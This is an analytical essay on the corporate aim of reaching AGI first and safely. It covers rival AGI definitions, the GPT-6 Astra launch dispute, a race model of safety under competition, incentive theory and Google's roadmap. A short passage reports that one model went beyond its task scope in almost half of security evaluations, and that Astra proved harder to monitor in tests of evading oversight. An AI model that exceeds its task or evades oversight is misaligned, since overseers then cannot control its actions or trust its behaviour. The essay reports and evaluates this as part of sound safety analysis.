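# The corporate goal of reaching AGI first and safely, and how it shapes companies' plans

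## What "AGI first and safely" means, and how to tell whether it changes a decision

In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (quoted in English by Business Standard). In the Arabic text of the interview (Morris, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*), he also describes reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first as the company's fixed compass.

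AGI is, loosely, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both aim to build it themselves, to stay at or near the front while they do so, and to do it safely. Being at the front means having a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time.

It is hard to say how much this aim explains, because Google and OpenAI also sell AI products and would want the best ones on the market even if nobody at either company cared about AGI.

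### Two ways to define AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system has to beat people at most paid work and do that work without somebody directing each step.

Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer to define AGI on a scale. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine existing definitions and then graded systems on performance (how a system ranks against people at a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that rank). A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most non-physical tasks. The comparison group is adults who already have the relevant skill, so a model's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

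The scale also has room for rival definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 already were AGI because they could do so many kinds of things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Morris and colleagues place these and OpenAI's definition on different levels:

| Level | Standard on most non-physical tasks | Definition that fits |
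|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | OpenAI's Charter |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | Superintelligence |

A company could therefore be first to Competent AGI and third to Exceptional AGI. The race was over by 2023 under the loosest definition, but under OpenAI's it might continue for years after a model had surpassed the median professional. Morris and colleagues point out another problem with using economic value as the measure, because a system may be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing.

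Definitions of AGI differ even within Google. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that he meant all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to invent a game like Go as well as play it. A system that can't generate new hypotheses could meet the first definition but not the second. Kavukcuoglu's definition, as reported in Segye Ilbo's *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*, also refers to "most tasks".

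In March 2026 another group at the laboratory conceded that there was no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing systems on ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, with private test questions and an independent auditor. They would rank the results against those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education who take the same tests. This group ought to be easier to beat than the skilled adults of 2023. They also judge existing tests too patchy for this purpose, with large gaps in attention, learning and social cognition.

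### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials.

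Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared more bluntly that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied, in remarks reported in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus added that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his own definition. Brockman, sharing Huang's statement, wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", which leaves open which of three successive models marks the arrival.

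Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops a system into small game-like environments without instructions and scores how efficiently it works out the rules. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports two scores for the same model. They differ because each run used a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. The lower score is probably the better one for comparing companies, since it comes from a common set-up. The higher one shows how far Astra gets when it can build on its earlier reasoning.

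Neither figure settles whether Astra is AGI. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called the result meaningful progress but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize's reason is that its environments are closed puzzles, unlike the real world.

OpenAI's own definition of AGI is based on paid work, and there is less evidence that Astra meets it. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), from Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the company, points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Live Science reports that when the independent firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of GDPval, Astra ranked well below where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had ranked. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business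 workflows. None of these tests covers a whole job held over months, so they cannot rule AGI out. But nobody has yet shown that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

No official body decides whether AGI has arrived, either. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American government's review of models before release is voluntary and gives no clearance, and that Europe has no check before release. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once tied payments to the arrival of AGI, which gave the two companies a reason to agree on a date, but the payments have not depended on it since April 2026. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people would probably not agree on the month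 or even the year. Google evidently does not think it has lost, since Kavukcuoglu still said the aim was to reach AGI first almost three months after Brockman said AGI had arrived.

### Measuring "first", "fast" and "safely"

In a weaker sense, "first" is easy enough to observe. Public rankings show which model leads this month, and release dates show how fast a company is moving. Release dates are the firmer evidence. A ranking can show that a company is near the front, but it is rather poor evidence of a two-point lead, because rankings differ from one another and change with the test settings. Live Science reports that at its launch Astra led on ARC-AGI-3 but stood no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index, and behind models from Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI revised five of its published figures for Astra after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI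 number came from a harness, not the model*. Earlier, OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 once testers changed two settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet partly gave way and accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use.

Nothing comparable exists for "safely". OpenAI calls Astra "our most aligned model", meaning that it keeps closest to what its users intend. The company has some evidence for this, since Astra never went beyond the scope of its task in OpenAI's security evaluations, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in almost half of the cases. But OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and Astra is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for its ability to attack computer systems.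 Whether Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how much weight each finding gets, and developers have no agreed weights. Burnell and colleagues leave a system's willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values out of their measure of AGI, as matters for separate study, so a company could in principle reach AGI by that measure without examining the system's safety.

Hassabis proposed a partial remedy in July 2026. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* describes his plan for an American standards body that would run common tests for cyber, biological and other dangers. Companies would hand over models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, objected that the plan has no step for what happens once a model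 turns out to be dangerous. He also says, in a response reproduced in thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, that experts disagree over whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%. People who disagree that much would not accept the same test result as safe enough.

### Roadmaps and safety documents

A company acts on its goal through a roadmap, its plan for what to research, build and release, in what order, and with what resources. A roadmap includes research bets, which are choices of method that take months to produce results, if they produce any. Kavukcuoglu traces Google's recent gains to bets his team made six or seven months earlier. A roadmap also covers compute (the chips and running time for training models and serving them to users), staff, the time set aside for testing, and release dates.

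Training models, serving customers, testing for safety and releasing early compete for chips and time. A chip that is training the next model cannot be used to serve customers at the same time, and Morris mentions that Kavukcuoglu helps settle disputes inside Google over its scarce in-house chips. Extra weeks of testing delay a release unless the testers start sooner. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, its largest training run so far, and slowed the release to add safety tests. "First" and "safely" conflict when a company decides how much of its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, to spend on testing.

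Companies write down in advance some of what they will do in that situation. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require extra safeguards. The company tests new models for these abilities and adds the safeguards when a model has reached a threshold or might have. For instance, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this threshold, so it limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A framework may also contain a competitor clause,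 which lets the company change its safeguards because of what rivals do.

The developer reports the results in a system card, or model card, which describes a model's tests, limits and risks. Because the developer usually writes the rules, runs most of the tests and edits the card, the card is better evidence of what the company chose to disclose than of everything it found.

### When a goal has changed a decision

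A stated goal changed a decision if it meets three conditions.

The goal can only have changed a decision if it came before the decision. If a company delays a model in June and explains only in July that safety has always come first, the explanation may be sincere, but the order of events gives no reason to believe it.

One sign that the goal changed a decision is that the company gave up something it would otherwise have kept, such as revenue, chips, customers or a place in the rankings. A company that promises to test a model for four weeks gives up nothing if the model would have gone unused for those weeks anyway.

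The goal of reaching AGI first and safely must explain the decision better than ordinary product competition, law or an accident does. This condition is the hardest to meet, because a company can have several reasons at once and outsiders rarely see how much each one counted. Often they can say only that the goal contributed.

"First and safely" is also a weak explanation because it fits whatever a company does. An early release can be attributed to wanting to be first, and a late one to wanting to be safe. The two goals therefore need separate tests, and each has to predict something that the other would not.

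Evidence for the three conditions varies in quality. From weakest to strongest:

1. Public statements. They fix the date of a goal, which is useful, but they cost little and often have investors or recruits as their audience. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era belongs here.
2. Leaked memos. Their authors were writing for colleagues and had less reason to pose. On the other hand, whoever leaks a memo picks which one.
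3. Contracts. The parties can enforce them, so the wording shows what each side would pay for or insist on. A clause may still cover an event that neither side expects.
4. Resource allocation. Money and chips spent on one thing are gone for another. The trouble is that the same data center can serve an AGI project and a search engine, so a total such as the roughly $205 billion that Business Standard expects Google's parent company to spend on AI in 2026 shows the scale of the effort better than its purpose.
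5. Models shipped or withheld. Here the company has taken the gain or borne the loss, and the date is usually public.

To illustrate the test, suppose a company called Larkfield announces in January that it will reach AGI first and safely, and promises eight weeks of outside testing for any model that crosses its cyber threshold. On June 1 it finishes a model that crosses the threshold. A rival releases a similar model the same week. Larkfield holds its model back for the full eight weeks and loses a large customer to the rival.

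Larkfield made its promise before the delay, and it did lose something by waiting. No law required the delay and nothing had gone wrong, so "safely" seems to have changed the decision. Then a leaked memo shows that the company's new data center could not have served the model before July 13. Larkfield therefore lost nothing by waiting for the first six of the eight weeks, and the safety goal explains only the last two.

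If Larkfield had cut the testing to three weeks to release the model sooner, it would have broken its promise, but that would be almost no evidence that the goal of AGI influenced the decision, because any software company with a close rival might do the same. To show that "AGI first" affected a decision, we would need a choice that hurts the current business, such as Larkfield taking a third of its chips away from paying customers and giving them to a research project with no foreseeable product.

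## Why a company may want to be first, and how racing can lower safety

Larkfield would give a third of its chips to research with no foreseeable product only if it thought reaching AGI first was worth a great deal. One possible reason is that the first company to build AGI might earn enormous profits. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI also cited safety as a reason.

The argument for trying to be first is roughly that somebody will build AGI whatever any one developer decides, so the world is better off if one of the more careful developers gets there first. A careful developer that is some months ahead can also spend those months on safety work without a rival overtaking it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes a version of this argument.

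Any of these steps can fail. The more companies act on the belief that somebody will build AGI, the more likely it is that somebody will. A developer is also a poor judge of whether it is more careful than its rivals. The last step depends on how long a lead lasts and whether the leader is willing to slow down and lose it.

### DeepMind's single team and OpenAI's counterweight

Hassabis told Fortune that he started DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, centers on his hope that DeepMind would be the first company to create AGI, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026). *Book review*, a discussion of the biography on the forum LessWrong, says he hoped to manage the danger by bringing the best AI developers together on one team. People sometimes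 likened this idea to the Manhattan Project. A single team with no close rival could spend as long as it liked on safety.

In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo claims that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and then use the lead to work on safeguards, and that OpenAI's founders wrecked this plan by starting a rival. DeepMind is not the source of this account.

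The founders gave their own account in emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Some are exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, and OpenAI published others itself, so both sides helped choose what the public can read. On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would probably happen anyway, he would like "someone other than Google" to get there first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman also proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later, almost six months before OpenAI launched that December, he described the mission as creating "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement".

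OpenAI's founders objected to DeepMind's single team mainly because of who would control the result. Musk complained in February 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, wrote to Musk to object to the structure he wanted for a new OpenAI company, which they said would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes this passage. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. People who agreed about the danger, and had set up a company together because of it, still did not trust one another with AGI. This is a problem for the claim that a careful developer should hold the lead, because somebody has to decide who counts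 as careful.

Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind at the time, told The Decoder (2024) that most of the emails' claims about DeepMind were "absolute rubbish" and that its staff were simply scientists trying to do good things with intelligence. He may well be right about their motives, but his denial doesn't settle whether DeepMind meant to be first.

The rivalry soon affected what OpenAI spent. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his staff, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. This is weak evidence that the AGI goal mattered, since any employer would consider raises if a competitor tried to hire away its whole staff. A July 2017 email is stronger evidence. In it, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results each year, an increase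 from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage. OpenAI had no significant product to sell then, so product competition does not explain the plan. But none of the four items is safety work. Sutskever seems to have assumed that OpenAI would use its lead well.

In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email, he proposed growing OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. Two weeks later, Shivon Zilis, who advised both Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk doubted that he could meaningfully do so.

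### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already modeled how such distrust might affect safety. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random from the range 0 to μ, with every value equally likely, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by an equal amount.

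The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and only the winner's precautions affect *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

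The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team can easily win by being reckless when μ is small, but when μ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that giving up safety rarely changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to how AI research stood in 2013, since developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level *s*. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs unchanged.

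- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. If its capability is *x*, all *n* − 1 rivals are below it with probability (*x*/μ)^(*n*−1). Raising its score by ε adds ε times the slope of this expression, and the average of the slope over all values of *x* is 1/μ, however many teams there are.
- Winning is worth *s* to the team, and having a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the expected gain from lowering safety is ε*se*/μ.
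- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

At equilibrium no team wants to move, so the gain equals the loss: *se*/μ = 1/*n*. This gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, which means that the chance of disaster is 50% in one case and 80% in the other. If the five teams reduce their enmity to 0.2, they choose 1 and there is no disaster at all.

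The teams stop cutting safety before it reaches zero because the gain from winning, *se*, shrinks as safety falls. If a team's AI and its rival's would both probably cause a disaster, the team gains little by winning.

We can also apply the formula to OpenAI's decision to enter the race, although Armstrong and colleagues wrote two years earlier and had no such case in mind. In the model, a single team takes every precaution because it has nobody to beat. Suppose a group of outsiders regards this team's success as no better than a disaster (*e* = 1). If they enter as equals with μ = 1, both teams choose safety of 0.5, and the newcomers win half the time and succeed in half of those cases. Entering makes sense for them because it raises their expected payoff from 0 to 0.25, but it also raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%, which is terrible for anyone who doesn't mind who wins.

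OpenAI's founders would presumably answer that one person controlling AGI would itself be a disaster. The model can represent that fear only as enmity, so it doesn't distinguish a justified fear of dictatorship from a grudge.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues find that, on the whole, information about teams' progress makes the race more dangerous, although some teams are more careful when they can see that nobody is close behind.

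When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the next team. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can draw level only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

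This matches the founders' argument that a lead leaves room for safety, but here the amount of room also depends on the enmity between rivals. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1 between bitter enemies, but 0.5 when enmity is 0.2. A company can therefore become safer by getting further ahead or by giving its rivals less reason to fear its success. New entrants tend to shrink the lead, since the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1).

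There is also a middle case, in which each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. A team with capability *x* then chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. The chances of disaster below come from putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

| Teams, μ and *e* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
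|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know any team's strength, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is behind, or whether the race is close, can't tell when recklessness would benefit it. Knowing every team's strength can be safer than knowing only one's own, as the last row shows, but only when enmity and μ are both low.

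This suggests that public rankings of AI systems may be more harmful than they seem. Companies can use them to see how close their rivals are, and in the model the leader cuts safety based on that information. But outsiders need the same rankings to see which systems might be dangerous, and the model doesn't include any outsiders who could act on this information.

The model simplifies AI development in other ways. It has one finish line, whereas AI companies release a new system every few months and may learn from the failures of the last one. In the model, safety always slows a team down, but in practice customers pay for reliable systems and some safety research makes them more useful. The model has no regulator, insurer or enforceable agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between pairs of teams and that teams could be unsure how safe they are.

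The model assumes that all teams have the same attitude to risk, which is its most serious limitation for the founders' argument. No team is the careful developer who ought to win, so the model can't show whether such a developer does more good by joining the race than harm by adding a competitor. The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the value of μ or *e* for real companies. It is more useful to know whether each one raises or lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups merge, share technology or agree on common aims, all of which would reduce either the number of teams or their enmity.

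### Rewarding speed when safety is hard to measure

Safety can also fall at a company with no rivals if its leaders sincerely want safety but can't observe it well, while they can see at once whether a model is on schedule. In the race model, by contrast, a team knows how safe it is and chooses to be less safe.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do two jobs but can measure only one of them. If the two compete for the worker's effort, a bonus for the measured job leads the worker to do more of it and less of the other. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the employer may do best to pay a flat salary with no bonus, even though the bonus would work well if the measured job were the only one.

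A much simplified version of their model shows how this happens. A researcher has 40 hours a week to divide between making a model more capable and looking for its dangerous failures. She likes both tasks but tires of each. Each hour on a task gives her 40 points of satisfaction, minus one point for every hour she has already spent on it. Without a bonus, she spends 20 hours on each.

Suppose an employee splits a 40-hour week evenly between capability and safety work. The company needs both, so the value of her week is the two numbers of hours multiplied together, or 400. The company then starts paying a bonus worth 20 points for each hour of capability work, which it can track through test scores. She moves hours from safety to capability until the next hour is worth the same to her on either task, which happens at 30 hours of capability work and 10 of safety work. The value of her week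 falls to 300, while the company's only measure of her work rises by half. With a bonus of 40 points, she does no safety work and the value is zero.

Safety work loses out in the example because the company can look up its place in the rankings but has no comparable number for safety. This happens without anyone being reckless. The researcher enjoys safety work as much as she did before, and the company would welcome more of it. Holmström and Milgrom's remedies include weaker bonuses and giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. The second remedy supports having a safety team with its own staff and head. Even then, the team can lose chips and testing time to colleagues whose results are easier to show.

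The effect would be weaker if safety failures came to light quickly and cost the people responsible their bonuses.

### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper"

NASA tried something similar in the 1990s. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted many small missions instead of a few expensive ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". The approach had successes, including Mars Pathfinder, which landed in July 1997. But in late 1999 NASA lost two Mars spacecraft within three months.

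Mars Climate Orbiter came too close to the planet in September because one piece of software gave the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds and the navigators read the figures as newton-seconds. Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December, most likely because its software registered a jolt from the opening landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. A test before the flight might have exposed this fault, but the sensors were miswired, and nobody repeated that part of the test after correcting the wiring.

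The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, a review panel led by the retired aerospace executive Thomas Young, reported in March 2000 that the project was underfunded by at least 30%. NASA had also fixed the launch date, the scientific goals and the rocket, so managers could cut only margin, meaning spare time, spare money and extra checks. Before the spacecraft was lost, everyone could see whether it was on budget and ready for its launch date, but not how much risk the missing checks had added.

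This fits Holmström and Milgrom's account fairly well and the race model badly, because no competitor was about to reach Mars first. But the shortage of money is a separate explanation, since a project with 30% too little money may fail even if its managers reward the right things. The incentives help to explain which parts of the project went short. Young's panel still thought "faster, better, cheaper" could work if managers kept adequate margins and told their superiors when they did not have them.

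An AI company differs from NASA in ways that probably make the problem worse. Mars Polar Lander's failure was obvious within hours, but an AI system with a dangerous flaw may work well and earn money for months. The company also faces pressure from rivals, so both models apply to it.

### How long a lead lasts

The argument for being first depends on the lead lasting long enough to be useful. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in 2026 it counted how long each model had stayed at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. The leader has also changed on a different index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon,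 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of Epoch's figures. GPT-4 may have been an exception, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both could be true, and under either one, today's leader can't expect a year's lead. A seven-week lead would be shorter than the eight weeks of outside testing that Larkfield promised.

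The Decoder also reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but Epoch counted models, and a company's new model often overtakes one of its own. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, for example, led one after the other for 194 days in all. By Epoch's published scores, OpenAI's models led from June 10, 2025 until the data ended in June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. So OpenAI as a company had something much closer to a lasting lead.

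OpenAI probably could not have used its lead to improve safety much, because it held first place by releasing one model after another and would have lost it by stopping. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23, 2026 with a score of 161.29, and 47 days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.00. The uncertainty around each score covers more than ten points, so a gap of 0.29 means that Anthropic had effectively caught up.

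Epoch's method may understate some leads. It counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top, and Epoch says several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only clear differences. A company may also have a better model that it has not released. For example, Epoch's table lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without an overall score. A secret lead may be the most useful kind for safety, because the leader can test its model without rivals knowing how far behind they are, but outsiders can't check that the lead exists or what the company does with it.

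These figures can't be put directly into the race model, because nobody can convert points on Epoch's index into the Δ used by Armstrong and colleagues. Still, the model gives little reason to expect a company to slow down if its rivals are seven weeks behind and it regards their success as a calamity.

Defenders of the argument can reply that even a short lead is useful, because a company at the front may influence what governments require and what other developers regard as normal. OpenAI's founders made this case early. A draft of the Charter that Altman sent to Musk in April 2018 states that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Brockman had written in January that OpenAI should give governments trusted advice and keep other developers honest by its example. A seven-week lead might be enough for that,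 particularly if the company regains it every year.

I think this reply is better than the original argument, but it supports a weaker goal. Governments will listen to a company that is usually among the best three or four, so influence is a reason to stay at the frontier but hardly a reason to be first. Staying at the frontier for influence also has a drawback that the founders did not account for, because it gives the other companies one more competitor to fear.

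A company can nearly always say that it has more influence inside the race than outside, and this claim is hard to check. The best evidence would be a safety rule that put the leader at some disadvantage and that rivals adopted because the leader had adopted it first. In terms of the race model, such a rule could improve safety more than a few extra weeks of lead would, if it gave the companies less reason to fear one another.

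## Google's roadmap: compute, models and people since 2023

Google can afford to stay at the frontier for longer than most developers. It designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and has very profitable products to pay for both. It also has a lot to lose if a rival gets ahead, because people can ask a chatbot what they used to ask Google's search engine. Google would have wanted better AI models after 2022 even if nobody there cared about AGI, so it is hard to tell what the goal of reaching AGI added to its plans.

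### Merging Google Brain and DeepMind

Google had two AI labs for nine years. It bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept it as a separate company, while Jeff Dean ran Google Brain inside Google. DeepMind was known for systems that played games and predicted protein shapes. Brain worked more on language models and on editing features for Google Photos, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT gets the headlines*.

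OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared losing its search business. On April 20, 2023, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind and put Demis Hassabis in charge. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the merger as a way to speed up Google's progress and develop more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

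In a message to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis wrote that building "ever more capable and general AI, safely and responsibly" meant solving very hard problems, and that for this the company needed "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. He described speed as a requirement for safe general AI, whereas in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team gains speed by giving up safety.

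Journalists saw a more commercial motive for the merger. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called it Google's latest move to keep from falling behind, and The Verge said the aim was to be more competitive and get AI products to market faster. According to Fortune (2023), Hassabis told an audience two weeks after the merger that the current priority was to put AI into more products, and that Google would develop AGI cautiously.

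In February 2026 he gave another reason, saying that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

The shortage of chips explains why Google merged the laboratories, but the goal of AGI does not explain very well why it did so in 2023. Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since 2010, and Google had owned both laboratories since 2014. The obvious change in the months before the merger was the success of a rival's product, ChatGPT, which Hassabis acknowledged had been a wake-up call. Frontier models had also come to need far more compute, however, so a company that cared only about AGI might have merged the laboratories at around the same time.

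### The 2024 goals and Brin's race to AGI

Early in 2024, Google's internal goals for the year leaked to Alex Heath of The Verge. The main one was to "deliver the world's most advanced, safe, and responsible AI", according to The Decoder's *Google aims to deliver "world's most advanced AI" in 2024*. The six others included providing useful personal devices, helping businesses through Google's cloud, and offering the world's most trusted products. The last was to improve the company's "velocity, efficiency, and productivity" and make lasting cost savings.

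None of the seven goals mentions AGI. The list also puts having the most advanced model and having the safest one in the same sentence without ranking them, so it gives no guidance for cases where the two aims conflict. Pichai wrote to staff about "tough choices" to make room for investment, and Google reportedly laid off thousands of people that January, after about 12,000 the year before. But the savings could have gone to any of the seven goals.

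Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was much more explicit in February 2025. He had given up his daily duties in 2019 and returned after ChatGPT appeared. In a memo to staff working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, he wrote, "Competition has accelerated immensely, and the final race to AGI is afoot." He thought Google had "all the ingredients to win this race" but needed to "turbocharge" its efforts. *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025) describes the memo, which The New York Times saw.

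Brin recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity", warning that working longer could lead to burnout. He complained that a number of staff worked less than 60 hours and that a few did "the bare minimum to get by", which he considered unproductive and demoralizing for everyone else. He also said staff could code more efficiently with Google's own AI.

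The memo did not change Google's official policy of three days a week in the office, and the passages Ma quotes don't mention safety. Brin used AGI, rather than search or advertising, to motivate the people who build Gemini, so the memo is fairly good evidence that he meant it. But it is poor evidence of what Google would sacrifice, because Google loses far less by asking staff for longer hours than by taking chips away from paying customers.

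Brin repeated the goal in public three months later. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, he walked into an interview that Hassabis was giving and said, "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI." VentureBeat called it the first time a Google executive had explicitly stated an intent to win the race.

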